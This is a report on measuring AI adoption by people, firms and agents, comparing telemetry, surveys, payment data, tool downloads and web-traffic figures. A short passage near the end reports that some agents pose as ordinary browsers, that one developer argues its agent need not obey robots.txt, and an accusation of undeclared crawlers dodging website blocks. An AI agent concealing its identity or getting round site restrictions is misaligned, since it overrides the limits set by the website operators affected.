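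A similar problem affects the gap between rich and poor countries, which Microsoft describes as widening. It has widened in percentage points but hardly changed in relative terms, and either measure alone gives the wrong impression. In the second quarter of 2026, 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North used AI, against 16.2% in the Global South. The gap was 12.6 points, up from 9.8 a year earlier. The North's rate was about 1.78 times the South's, compared with 1.75 times in early 2025. The South's rate grew slightly faster in the latest quarter, by 5.2% against 4.7%.

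### Russia, Iran and China

Microsoft estimated AI use in the first half of 2025 at 7.6% in Russia and 9.6% in Iran, but it warns that its telemetry is limited in both countries and in parts of China. The Russian politician Anton Gorelkin objected to the findings on the same grounds, pointing out that Microsoft had withdrawn from the Russian market.

Microsoft listed Russia and Iran among the 15 economies where AI use had grown fastest by early 2026, with increases of 25% and 31%. Growth measured from limited data may reflect a change in which users still send data. For example, if offices stop using Windows and students don't, the share of AI users in the telemetry could rise even though nobody has started using AI.

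AI users in China are even harder to count, and Misra and colleagues give two figures for their share of the population. Their country table has 15.4%, while their chart of the effect of DeepSeek shows the share rising from 8% to 20% after the company released its model in January 2025. The figures differ because the table averages data going back to late 2024, before the release, while the chart uses a three-month rolling average. They estimate that the 20% share amounts to more than 195 million AI users, the most of any country.

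According to AIport, Microsoft's figure for China in the second half of 2025 was 16.3%. If so, either Chinese use fell after the DeepSeek surge, which Misra and colleagues had thought was lasting, or the two figures cover different periods or were calculated differently. But AIport may have mistaken Microsoft's global figure for that half-year, which was also 16.3%, for the Chinese one.

China's official statistics, as reported by AIport, put generative AI use at about 36.5% of the population in 2025, far above 16.3%. The official figure covers all 1.4 billion people in China, which gives about 510 million users. The 16.3% figure covers only the roughly 975 million of working age, which gives about 160 million. The official count of users is therefore about three times as high, although the percentage is only a little more than twice as high.

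Microsoft's product list probably explains much of the gap. The list omits Doubao, a ByteDance chatbot that reportedly has more than 100 million users a day, and Yuanbao, an assistant inside the messaging app WeChat. Many Doubao users may also use DeepSeek, so the missing users can't simply be added to the total. But a product that large is a major omission from a national total of 160 to 195 million. Even if every Chinese user agreed to share data with Microsoft, use of Doubao and Yuanbao would still go uncounted because neither is on the list.

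AIport adds that people in China, Russia and Iran often reach foreign chatbots through VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from another country. This could add their activity to the wrong country's total and inflate the figures for places with many VPN servers. Whether it does depends on how Microsoft locates devices, which Misra and colleagues don't explain.

### Web traffic, polls and company data

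The other ways of counting users have different strengths. The table compares them on four things that often cause trouble.

| | Microsoft's telemetry | Web traffic | Polls | AI companies' own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone apps | Extrapolated from desktop use | Mostly missed | Included, if people remember | Included for the company's own app |
| AI inside other products | Left out | Missed | Included, if people notice it | Visible as requests, not as people |
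| Shared accounts or devices | May count as one person | May count as one visitor | Each person answers separately | May count as one user |
| Intensity of use | Left out, since one visit is enough | Number of visits | Only if the question covers it | Recorded in detail |

Web-traffic estimates don't depend on one company's operating system, but they measure visits, and a thousand visits could come from a thousand people or from ten. Misra and colleagues describe a World Bank ranking of countries by visits to ChatGPT per internet user, in which Brunei, Suriname and St Kitts and Nevis came top. They suspect that a few heavy users had a large effect in such small populations. Automated users can also generate visits.

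Dividing by internet users also raises the figures for countries where few people are online. Misra and colleagues estimate that 12% of Zambia's working-age population uses AI, compared with 34% of Zambians with internet access. A traffic-based figure for Zambia could be closer to either number, depending on the denominator. The OECD's 28% is a share of the population, so it isn't comparable to a rate per internet user.

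Polls are the only one of these methods that counts people directly instead of starting with devices or accounts. They can include someone who uses AI only on a friend's phone, and pollsters can ask how often people use AI and for what. Epoch AI and various national organisations run polls, but comparable ones are scarce outside the United States, which is the main reason Microsoft's researchers turned to telemetry. Pollsters also rely on people knowing that they have used AI. Two people who read the automatic summaries above their search results may give different answers about whether they have used it.

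The wording and date matter as much as the method. Misra and colleagues quote a Pew Research Center poll in which 23% of American adults had used ChatGPT. That is less than half of the AI Index's 53%, but Pew published its figure in March 2024, asked about only one product, and included adults of all ages. Only 6% of those aged 65 and over had used ChatGPT. To see the effect of age alone, suppose that a fifth of adults are over 64 and that 10% of them use AI. If 53% of younger adults use it, the rate for all adults would be about 44%.

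AI companies have the most detailed records, but only of their own customers. Misra and colleagues cite 400 million ChatGPT users by February 2025, about half of the 800 million people who, based on Microsoft's 15.1% figure, used any AI product in that half-year. The two figures are compatible, but comparing them isn't a strict test because people can have several accounts and the periods differ. Totals from different companies can't be added together, since many people use more than one chatbot.

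Anthropic publishes a measure that avoids counting users at all. Its AI Usage Index compares a country's share of the use of Claude, the company's chatbot, with its share of the world's working-age population:

AI Usage Index = share of Claude use ÷ share of working-age population

A country with 4% of Claude use and 1% of the working-age population would score 4. The score is useful for finding where Claude is unusually popular, but it can't show growth, because every country's score would stay the same if everyone used Claude twice as much. A high score could also come from a small number of programmers who use Claude all day.

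Anthropic's data are more useful for studying what people do with AI. Stanford HAI reports that computer and mathematical tasks made up close to 40% of Claude use throughout 2025, while the share for education and library work rose from 9% to about 14%. Anthropic also classifies conversations by whether the user hands Claude a whole task or works on it with Claude. The share in which users handed over a whole task rose from 41% in January to 49% in August, then fell to 45% in November. Polls and traffic counts could not easily detect such a change. But people who choose Claude may differ from people who choose ChatGPT or Doubao, so these shares describe one product's users and not AI use in general.

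### Levels and trends

Levels from different series can't be compared without a lot of adjustment. The figures of 17.8%, 28% and 53% therefore don't show that AI use tripled in early 2026, or that Americans use AI three times as much as the rest of the world. They are even less comparable with the 88% of organisations that use AI, a figure from a survey of firms that Stanford HAI also quotes, because a company can count as a user when only a few of its staff use AI.

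Summaries of the data can introduce further errors. Stanford HAI calls Microsoft's estimates "survey-based", which hides the main reason they differ from the 53%. It also gives average use as about 27% in Europe and 22% in North America, whereas Misra and colleagues report 27% in North America and 22% in Europe and Central Asia. The original dataset is a safer source for these figures.

Trends within one series are much more reliable, because many errors stay about the same from one edition to the next. Even if Microsoft's method misses half of American users every quarter, the rise from 26.3% to 33.0% still shows that use is growing. Telemetry also detects changes quickly. Microsoft's researchers could see DeepSeek's effect in China within weeks, whereas a yearly survey would have blurred it or missed its timing.

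But some errors change over time, including the error from blending. In the invented country, suppose the world average rises from 20% to 24% while the country's own observed use stays at 40%. The blended share rises from 30% to 32%, and the final estimate from 30.3% to 32.1%. Microsoft would report growth of almost two points even though observed use had not changed. Changes in web habits can also raise the estimate. If Microsoft raised the country's mobile factor from 1.2 to 1.5 because people there had started browsing more on their phones, the estimate would rise to 34.1% without any new evidence of AI use.

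The product list can distort trends in the opposite direction. If millions of people switched from ChatGPT to a chatbot that isn't among the 19, they would disappear from the figures. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) notes that the series covers only standalone websites and apps, so people who began using AI mainly through their word processor or email would also disappear. As companies build AI into more of their software, Microsoft's series could therefore level off while use keeps rising.

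Microsoft's reporting period has also changed, from half-years to quarters, which makes it hard to tell whether growth has slowed. Its world figure rose by 1.5 points between the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, then by 1.0 point in the second quarter. If each figure is an average for its period, the midpoints are about four and a half months apart for the first rise and three for the second, so growth was steady at about a third of a point a month. If the half-year figure instead describes December 2025, growth did slow. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) defines users as people who used AI "during the reported period", which fits the first reading better, but the company has also described the earlier figure for the Emirates as the rate "at the end of 2025".

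These effects could easily explain a change of one point in a quarter, or of two or three places in the ranking, but not a rise of several points over a year in a country with good data sharing, such as South Korea's increase from 25.9% to 40.6%.

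## Counting organisations that use AI, and the deployments nobody reports

Estimates of the share of organisations that use AI differ even more than estimates of the share of people who do. In 2026, the consulting firm McKinsey estimated the share at 89%, while the US Census Bureau's rate for American firms was 25%.

The Census Bureau questions firms every two weeks for its Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The survey's AI use rate reached 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's copy of the series. The Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025) reports figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, showing that 19.95% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The OECD's *AI adoption by small and medium-sized enterprises*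 reports that the share of firms using AI across OECD countries rose from 5.6% in 2020 to 14% in 2024.

McKinsey's 89% comes from an online survey that Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) describe in *The state of AI in 2026*. The AI Index's 88% matches McKinsey's result for 2025 and probably comes from the same series.

Other estimates are in between. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives by central-bank and university economists, found that 69% of firms used AI. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports 55.9%, based on payment records from Ramp, an American company that manages business spending.

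| Source | Population | What counts as use | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | US firms with employees, except farms | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 25.0% (to 1 November 2026) |
| Eurostat | EU firms with at least 10 employees | Use of AI technologies | 19.95% (2025) |
| OECD | Firms in OECD countries | Varies by national survey | 14% (2024) |
| Ramp | Ramp's US customers | A payment for AI during the month | 55.9% (September 2026) |
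| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Active use, as reported by executives | 69% (published February 2026) |
| McKinsey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | 89% (May–June 2026) |

### Firm size and weighting

About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but firms with 250 or more provide 56% of the jobs, according to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), a Federal Reserve note comparing several surveys. The next table combines these shares with the Census Bureau's AI-use rates by firm size, which come from Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) and are averaged over six surveys to early October 2026. The rate for the smallest firms is a simple average of the rates for four narrower size groups.

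| Employees | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95.0% | 26.6% | 22.6% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |
| Overall rate, weighted by firms | | | 23% |
| Overall rate, weighted by jobs | | | 34% |

The same answers therefore mean that 23% of firms use AI, or that 34% of employees work for a firm that does.

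Large firms are far more common in McKinsey's sample than in the economy, and 36% of respondents work for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of the world economy, which doesn't correct for firm size. The 89% is also a share of respondents, so a company with three respondents would count three times.

But firm size can't explain most of the gap, because only 40.7% of the largest American firms in the table reported using AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, uses Census Bureau data from around the end of 2025 and found rates of only 50–60% even among very large firms in information, finance and professional services.

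Allen examines a similar gap between the Census Bureau's 18% for December 2025 and the 78% in a survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. The 78% is weighted by jobs. Weighted the same way, the Census Bureau's rate for almost the same period was 32%, which closes only 14 of the 60 points. Allen thinks differences in samples and units are probably the main cause of the gap, but this comparison suggests otherwise.

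### What counts as use

Question wording can have a larger effect than weighting. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about use "in any of its business functions", which includes tasks such as marketing and accounting. Allen's growth figures imply a rate of about 9.6% in September 2025, and the first survey with the new wording gave 17.3%. The rate for manufacturers rose by 159%, more than in any other industry Allen examined, perhaps because many manufacturers use AI in the office but not on the production line.

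The wording changed again in October 2026, after a presidential order renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". The question now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note giving the old name, and has new examples. The national rate went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then 25.0%, so the change has had little visible effect. In health care and social assistance, the rate fell from 27.6% to 24.6%, but it had also fallen by three points between two surveys in early 2026, when the wording stayed the same.

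The Atlanta survey gives executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics and autonomous vehicles. A manager whose factory has robot arms might tick "robotics" there but answer no to the Census Bureau's question. If only text generation with large language models counts, the Atlanta figure falls from 78% to 54%. That is still well above the Census Bureau's 32%, even though the Bureau's question covers all kinds of AI.

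Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in who answers the surveys. Executives may know more about their firms' use of AI, but they may also feel pressure to report it. About 10–11% of the Census Bureau's respondents said they didn't know whether their firm used AI. Even if all those firms used it, the rate at the end of 2025 would have been only about 29%. The response rate is also low, at about 10% for the surveys Bonney and colleagues analysed. People interested in AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it, which would raise McKinsey's figure. This should matter less for the Census Bureau, whose questionnaire also covers prices, revenue and employment.

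High rates also appear outside consultancies' surveys, such as the 69% from Yotzov and colleagues, but they can include very light use. The executives in that survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect from AI on their firm's employment or productivity over three years. In McKinsey's survey, 44% of respondents whose organisations use AI said they were at least scaling it up, while the rest were still experimenting or running pilots. Those at least scaling up make up about 39% of all respondents, less than half of the headline figure.

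McKinsey's long-run trend must also be interpreted carefully, because the firm has used four definitions of AI adoption since 2017. In its first survey, organisations counted if they had AI in a core part of the business or used it at scale. Later they only had to have adopted AI in one function, and since 2025 they have had to use it there regularly. The share rose from 78% to 88% when McKinsey introduced the 2025 definition. The new wording probably didn't cause the rise, since it sounds stricter.

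Ramp's figure covers only its own customers, but the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, presents it as showing that more than half of all businesses pay for AI. If those customers were typical and the Census Bureau's rate were right, more than half of the firms paying for AI would not have used it in the past two weeks. It is much more likely that Ramp's customers use AI more than other firms do. As Benaich points out, payment data also miss free tools and anything a customer buys outside Ramp, while including subscriptions that nobody uses.

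The Census Bureau's survey is the best of these sources for estimating the share of American businesses that use AI, because its sample is large and resembles the population of firms. Allen treats the Atlanta figure as an upper bound on how many people have access to AI at work. McKinsey's survey is more useful for learning what large companies do with AI than for estimating how many organisations use it.

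### The OECD's study of 15 countries

National averages don't show whether large firms use AI more because of their size or because they are in different industries. To separate the two, *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026) analyses official firm-level surveys from 15 OECD countries. Firms' answers are confidential, so the OECD sent the same statistical program to experts in each country who had access to the records. They ran it and sent back the results without sharing the confidential data. This made the analysis consistent across countries, although the surveys themselves differed.

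Firms with at least 250 employees were on average 20 percentage points more likely to use AI than small firms with similar characteristics. The gap ranged from 5 points in Korea to 37 in Belgium. Regression results in Calvino's *AI, human capital and productivity* (2026), a set of slides on the same research, show a much smaller advantage for firms with 50 to 249 employees, ranging from about 1 to 16 points.

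Part of this gap comes from treating AI use as a yes-or-no question. Suppose every department in every firm has a 5% chance of using AI. A firm with two departments then has about a 10% chance of counting as an AI user, while a firm with 20 departments has about a 64% chance. The larger firm looks far more advanced, even though its departments are no more likely to use AI.

Firms that used AI were also more productive, with turnover per employee from 7.7% (in France) to 31% (in Belgium) higher. But they also tended to have more digital technology and more skilled staff. After Calvino and colleagues accounted for those differences, the advantage remained statistically significant in only two of ten countries. This suggests that much of the original gap came from well-equipped firms being more likely to adopt AI, though AI may still have had an effect in the other eight countries. The surveys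 ran from 2017 to 2023, so they provide little evidence about the effects of generative AI.

The study opens with a chart of average AI use across the OECD, which shows how an average can hide gaps in the data. The chart gives an average whenever at least 60% of member countries have data. When a country has no figure for a year, the chart uses its latest one from the previous three periods, if there is one. It then averages each three-year period, which understates current use when use is growing quickly. If use rose from 6% to 10% and then 14%, the last point would be 10%. The average also gives every country the same weight, so Estonia counts as much as Japan.

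### The OECD.AI Index

A composite index can hide even more, because it combines many such series into one score. In February 2026, the OECD (2026) introduced one, the OECD.AI Index, to assess how far member countries have put its recommendation on AI into practice. The index combines existing indicators from the OECD's AI observatory with new ones, for a total of 28 in five policy areas.

The index gathers previously scattered information and makes countries easier to compare. It doesn't measure diffusion directly, since a country could score well on policy even if few of its firms use AI. The OECD lists "missing-value imputation" (filling gaps with estimates) among the steps in calculating the scores.

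Filling gaps with estimates can mislead. A hypothetical country scores 80, 70 and 60 on three indicators but has no data for a fourth, AI use by firms. If statisticians fill the gap with the average of the other three, the overall score is 70. If the true value for firms is 20, the score should be 57.5. A country's score could therefore fall when its government starts collecting the missing data. Trackers could make the problem visible by publishing, beside each country's score, the number of estimated values and the range of scores that other plausible estimates would give.

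### Private deployments and their traces

A private deployment is the use of AI on an organisation's own systems or under contract, without a public record. These deployments leave indirect traces, but none is a reliable measure of use.

| Form | Main traces | Why they mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on an organisation's own machines | Download counts | One download may serve thousands of people or nobody, and automated systems may download a model repeatedly |
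| Model under a cloud contract | Cloud revenue | Revenue may include other services, and it can fall when prices do even if use is rising |
| AI inside purchased software | Procurement records | A contract may not mention AI, and the buyer may never switch it on |
| Employees' unsanctioned use | Surveys of workers, web traffic | Employees may hide it, and traffic data rarely identify the employer |
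| Military or intelligence use | Budgets, contract notices, job advertisements | Secret programmes are missing, and a published contract may be only for a trial |

Job advertisements can point to all these forms except unsanctioned use, but they mostly reveal organisations that need specialists. A firm that builds its own system may advertise for machine-learning engineers, while one that buys software with AI built in does not need to. Calvino's slides compare three ways of finding British AI firms in 2019. Firms that held intellectual property in AI, or whose websites mentioned it, were concentrated in the information and communications sector. Firms that advertised AI jobs were spread more widely across the economy. A tracker using only one of these sources would therefore misrepresent which industries use AI.

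Procurement records may also be getting less useful for measuring AI use, because a company that builds software with AI instead of buying it uses more AI but signs fewer software contracts. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools.

Official surveys of firms probably miss a lot of unsanctioned use. Allen doubts that such use still explains much of the difference between surveys, because executives themselves now report high rates of use. But the Census Bureau's respondents seem to miss a lot of what employees do with AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, which provide 41% of jobs. In another survey from about the same time, which Allen also uses, 35% of workers said they had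 used generative AI for their jobs in the previous week. For both figures to be right, about 86% of the employees in that 23% of firms would have to use AI. The survey of workers is not limited to private firms, which may explain some of this discrepancy but probably not all of it.

### One download, 20,000 staff

Suppose an American hospital group downloads an open-weight language model once, installs it on its own servers and gives 20,000 staff access to it. That is more people than most firms employ, but the deployment would barely appear in any tracker.

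| Source | What it would record |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's model database | No change, since the model already has an entry |
| Epoch AI's chip data | New chips in the sales total, but a site far too small for the list of data centres |
| Download counter | One download |
| Microsoft's telemetry | No AI use, since the hospital's tool isn't among the 19 products it covers |
| Ramp's payment data | No payment for the model |
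| Census Bureau, weighted by firms | One firm that uses AI, if it is in the sample and responds |
| Census Bureau, weighted by jobs | 20,000 jobs at a firm that uses AI, even if only 50 people use the model |
| McKinsey's survey | Nothing, unless somebody from the hospital takes part |
| Poll of workers | The staff who use it, in proportion to their share of the sample, if they recognise it as AI |

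Even the Census Bureau's survey might not show a change, because the hospital group would already have answered yes if one employee in the marketing department was using a chatbot before the download. The sector figures are no more informative, because health care and social assistance includes child care, and the hospital group and a nursery with five employees each count as one firm. If the group started using AI in the same month that two nurseries stopped, the sector's rate would fall even though thousands more people were using AI.

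If the group rented the same model from a cloud company instead, the download count would stay at zero. The cloud company would have detailed records of use, but the public would see only a tiny addition to the company's revenue. If the model came as part of the hospital's patient-record software, the software company might have the best records, and the staff might not realise they were using AI.

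### Who could measure private deployments

Statistical offices could come closest to counting unreported deployments by also asking how many employees used AI in the past week and where the models run. The hospital group could then report, for example, 12,000 users and a model on its own servers. The answers would still depend on what managers know, so a matching survey of workers would help check them.

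From November 2025 to February 2026, the Census Bureau added temporary questions about AI use in 15 business functions, and about 117,000 firms responded. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer functions. This is much more informative than a yes or no, but one function could involve two people or 2,000. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) lists topics including training, workflow changes and reasons for not using AI, but not where models run.

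Cloud companies could publish total AI use by sector and country, without naming customers. Such totals would cover rented models well but miss models that hospitals run on their own servers. They would also need rules for resellers. Otherwise, if a software company rents a model and sells the resulting service to hospitals, that use would be counted under software instead of healthcare. Existing disclosures are far less detailed. Calvino and colleagues cite an analysis of ChatGPT from mid-2025 in which 27% of 2.6 billion daily messages, or about 700 million, were about work. The figure doesn't show which industries or how many employers those messages came from.

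Governments could start by listing their own AI systems, which they can do without anyone else's permission. But only six of 36 OECD countries have an open register of the algorithms their governments use, and 11 have a formal transparency standard, according to the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government*. Only ten report measuring any effects of their AI systems, although half say that evidence of potential savings or efficiency informs their decisions to adopt them.

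To be useful for measuring diffusion, registers also have to record more than a system's existence. Otherwise, a translation tool for 12 clerks and one for an entire ministry would each count as one entry. Military and intelligence systems are the least likely to appear, because even a list of their names could reveal what a government can do.

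## Counting AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal by using tools, with limited human direction. Published totals for agents range from 30, the number of products in an academic index, to almost two billion, an estimate of how many agents new AI chips could run at once on a cheap model. Both could be right, because they count different things. Agents are also harder to count than people or companies, because one agent can launch dozens of helpers and shut them all down within minutes.

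### Five units

A count of agents could use any of these units:

- **Agent products** are what companies release under a name, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent.
- **Configured agents** are saved combinations of instructions, tools and permissions. A firm might set up one agent to answer customers' emails and another to chase unpaid invoices, both with the same product.
- **Running instances** are sessions of a model that are working on a task.
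- **Tools** are pieces of software that let an agent do something, such as read a calendar or make a payment.
- **Actions** are single steps, such as running a command or opening a web page. Websites see only the actions that reach them, as traffic.

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a large program. The agent works for an hour, during which it launches 50 sub-agents that run for ten minutes each. This is realistic, since SemiAnalysis describes agent sessions that launch bursts of short-lived sub-agents. In the table, all 51 agents have the same three tools, and each takes 20 actions, two of which are requests for web pages.

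| Unit | Count in this case |
|---|---|
| Agent products | 1, or no change if the product is already on the list |
| Configured agents | 1 if the helpers have no saved set-up, 2 if they share one, 51 if each has its own |
| Running instances | 51 at the peak |
| Tools | 3 |
| Actions | 1,020 |
| Web requests | 102 |

Even the number of running instances depends on how one measures it. The programmer started 51 agents that day, but together they ran for 560 minutes, so an average of 0.39 agents were running at any time over the 24 hours. If a million programmers did the same every day, they would start 51 million agents a day, and on average about 390,000 would be running at any time.

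### Products in the AI Agent Index

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) compiled the most detailed list of agent products, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They used AI research tools to find 95 candidates, then screened them by hand and kept 30. The list describes the products as of 31 December 2025.

A product had to pass four tests of agency. It had to work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change something outside the conversation, and adapt to new tasks. It also had to be important in at least one of these ways:

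- at least 10,000 searches, or 20,000 "stars" (users' bookmarks) on GitHub for open-source projects
- a developer worth at least $1 billion
- a developer that had signed certain safety commitments, belonged to an industry safety group or appeared in the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index

Finally, an agent had to be public, general-purpose and usable without programming expertise. This excludes specialised agents and those that companies run only internally. Claude Code is on the list because it can do general tasks by writing code, but GitHub Copilot is not. The list would leave out a legal agent even if every law firm in a country used it.

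The 30 products are 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. Many of the platforms let customers build their own agents, but the index generally has only one entry per platform. If 10,000 firms each built five agents with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, the index would still have one entry for all 50,000.

Another list, AIAgentsList.com, has more than 600 "agentic" systems and products, 20 times as many as the 2025 index. Staufer and colleagues checked their candidates against it, so most of the difference presumably comes from their stricter inclusion rules. Those rules also changed between editions, and the 2025 index covers fewer systems than the 2024 one, in more depth, even though companies were releasing agents faster. The number of entries therefore doesn't show whether the number of agents is rising or falling.

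The index is much better evidence of what companies disclose. Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields for each product, 1,350 in all, and found no public information for 227 of them (17%). Information was missing for 135 of the 240 fields on safety, evaluation and social impact (56%), compared with 92 of the other 1,110 (about 8%). Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, while Moonshot AI's and Manus's products had it in just one.

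An empty field means that the researchers found no public information, not that they confirmed an absence, so the 135 gaps don't show that companies skipped 135 safety measures. Gaps were most common among business platforms, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat applications, and some business platform developers may share this information privately with customers. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

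### Tools that agents use

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, worked with the Bank of England to study AI agents by examining their tools. AISI's *How are AI Agents used?* covers 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI agents to other software. A developer wraps a service, such as a calendar or a cryptocurrency wallet, in a small program called an MCP server, and any compatible agent can then use the tools that the server offers.

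In about a year, the number of public tools rose about 35-fold, from around 5,000 to 177,000, and downloads rose 175-fold, from 80,000 to 14 million. The number of published tools may become a weaker sign of demand as tools get easier to make, because a developer who can make one in minutes may publish many that nobody uses. AISI detected help from AI in 55% of the servers created in January 2026, up from 6% a year earlier.

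Action tools, which let an agent change something in another system instead of only reading or analysing it, rose from 24% to 65% of downloads over 16 months. Tools for controlling computers and browsers accounted for most of the increase. Downloads of the other tools also grew. They made up 35% of the 14 million downloads, or 4.9 million, which is about 60 times the earlier total for all tools.

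Tools for software development and IT make up 67% of the published tools and 90% of downloads. AISI used a US database of occupations to rate the stakes of the work that tools support, and found that most action tools support medium-stakes jobs such as managing computer systems. Finance is the exception, with more action tools for high-stakes jobs than the general pattern predicts. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. Many of them handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken payment may be impossible to reverse. But AISI counted the servers rather than the payments agents made with them, which could be many or almost none.

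Downloads are as poor a guide to the number of users here as they are for open-weight models. Automated tests that keep reinstalling the same package could partly explain why software tools have such a large share of downloads. If the programmer with 50 helpers already had the three tools installed, the download count would not change.

The study also covers only public tools. It misses private ones, such as those a bank builds for its own agents, and tools built into a product. Staufer and colleagues found support for MCP in 20 of the 30 products they examined, so a third of even the best-known agents may not use MCP tools. In the study, about half of action-tool downloads came from the United States and only about 5% from China, but the data come from the Python Package Index, whose users are mostly Western. AISI warns that regions with other distribution channels may be underrepresented.

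### Automated web traffic

Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages for many websites, estimates how much of their traffic comes from software. The automated share was 57.4% in early June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had predicted in March that bots would not pass 50% until the end of 2027.

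A bot is any program that visits websites automatically. Crawlers are bots that go from page to page collecting content, such as for a search engine or to train an AI model. An AI agent may also act as a bot when it opens pages to complete a task for somebody. The 57.4% includes all of these, but SiliconANGLE attributes the whole share to "agentic bots", and FutureCIO (2026) writes that AI agents generate more than half of all web requests. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* encouraged the confusion by announcing that "agent traffic" had crossed a historic threshold and then giving the share of all non-human traffic as evidence.

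Cloudflare's own breakdown suggests that agents are a small part of the total. In June 2026, 52% of the crawler requests it could classify by purpose were for AI training, up from 22% in spring 2025. Crawlers that mix search, agent use and training made more than 36% of these requests. If these categories don't overlap, less than 12% is left for all other purposes.

Fortune reports that HUMAN Security, a cybersecurity firm, found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, or almost 80-fold. Training crawlers still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic, and agents shared the remaining 32.5% with other AI bots. Even after an 80-fold rise, agents could account for a small share of all web traffic. If they had made one in every 10,000 web requests and total traffic stayed the same, they would now make about 80 in 10,000, or less than 1%.

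Cloudflare's percentage has other limits. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* points out that the figure covers only requests for HTML pages, the basic documents of the web. It excludes video, email and mobile apps, and would miss an agent that gets its data through an MCP tool without opening a page. The automated share can also rise when bot traffic stays the same. If people and bots each make 50 requests, and people then open a quarter fewer pages because a chatbot answers their questions, the automated share rises from 50% to 57%.

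Websites often can't tell which visitors are agents. Browsers send each site a "user-agent string", a line of text that names the software, but the sender can write anything there. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 products publish stable strings and their internet addresses, which websites can check. Another six use strings that look like Chrome's and connect from a home or local address, so a website may count their visits as human.

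Developers sometimes disagree with websites about whether an agent should identify itself. Perplexity, whose browser Comet has a built-in agent, argues that an AI assistant fetching a page for its user works like a human assistant. On that view, the agent doesn't have to obey robots.txt, a file that lists what automated visitors may open on a site. Amazon objected that Comet didn't identify itself as an agent, and the dispute went to court. Cloudflare has also accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around websites' blocks.

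Even with perfect labels, we could not count agents from their traffic. Suppose agents make 30 million requests to a group of websites in a day. If each task takes 10 requests, that is 3 million tasks, but if each takes 500, it is only 60,000. The number of agents could be smaller, because one agent may do many tasks. Galilee, Papper and Galloni report in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that Cloudflare sees billions of requests from well-behaved bots for pages that haven't changed since the last visit. A badly designed bot can therefore generate far more traffic than a useful one. An agent that works all day on files on its user's computer may generate no website traffic.

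### Totals in the millions and billions

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that attracted wide attention in early 2026, had more than a million sign-ups, one of the best-known headline totals. A sign-up is closest to a configured agent, but one person with a short script can register thousands of accounts, an account remains after its agent stops running, and a person can pretend to be an agent. The number of accounts therefore doesn't show how many agents were active, and it is an even worse guide to how many people were running them.

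Larger totals usually come from estimates based on computing capacity. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate how many agents could run on the AI chips produced from 2025 to 2027. They start with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, and calculate how many Nvidia GB300 chips could be made with it. They then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. They count one continuously running session as one agent, so the programmer's 50 helpers would add only about a third of an agent over a day.

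Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a figure of 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents for the most capable models. The "hundreds of millions" in the title is above that range and requires more efficient models. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient Chinese model, Li and Bye get about 1.9 billion. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls nearly 2 billion the upper bound, but Li and Bye calculated it from their central assumption about hardware, so more hardware or an even more efficient model would raise it.

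These figures assume that every chip runs agents, but some will be training models or waiting for a data centre to open. In their estimate of future revenue, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of computing capacity serves paying customers. The same assumption would reduce 33–171 million agents to about 7–34 million.

They also compare the agents with 140 to 700 million full-time employees. This range is 4.2 times the range for agents because an agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, while a full-time employee works 40. The comparison covers only hours, and an agent might do in one hour what takes a person a day, or spend the hour on something a person would have to redo.

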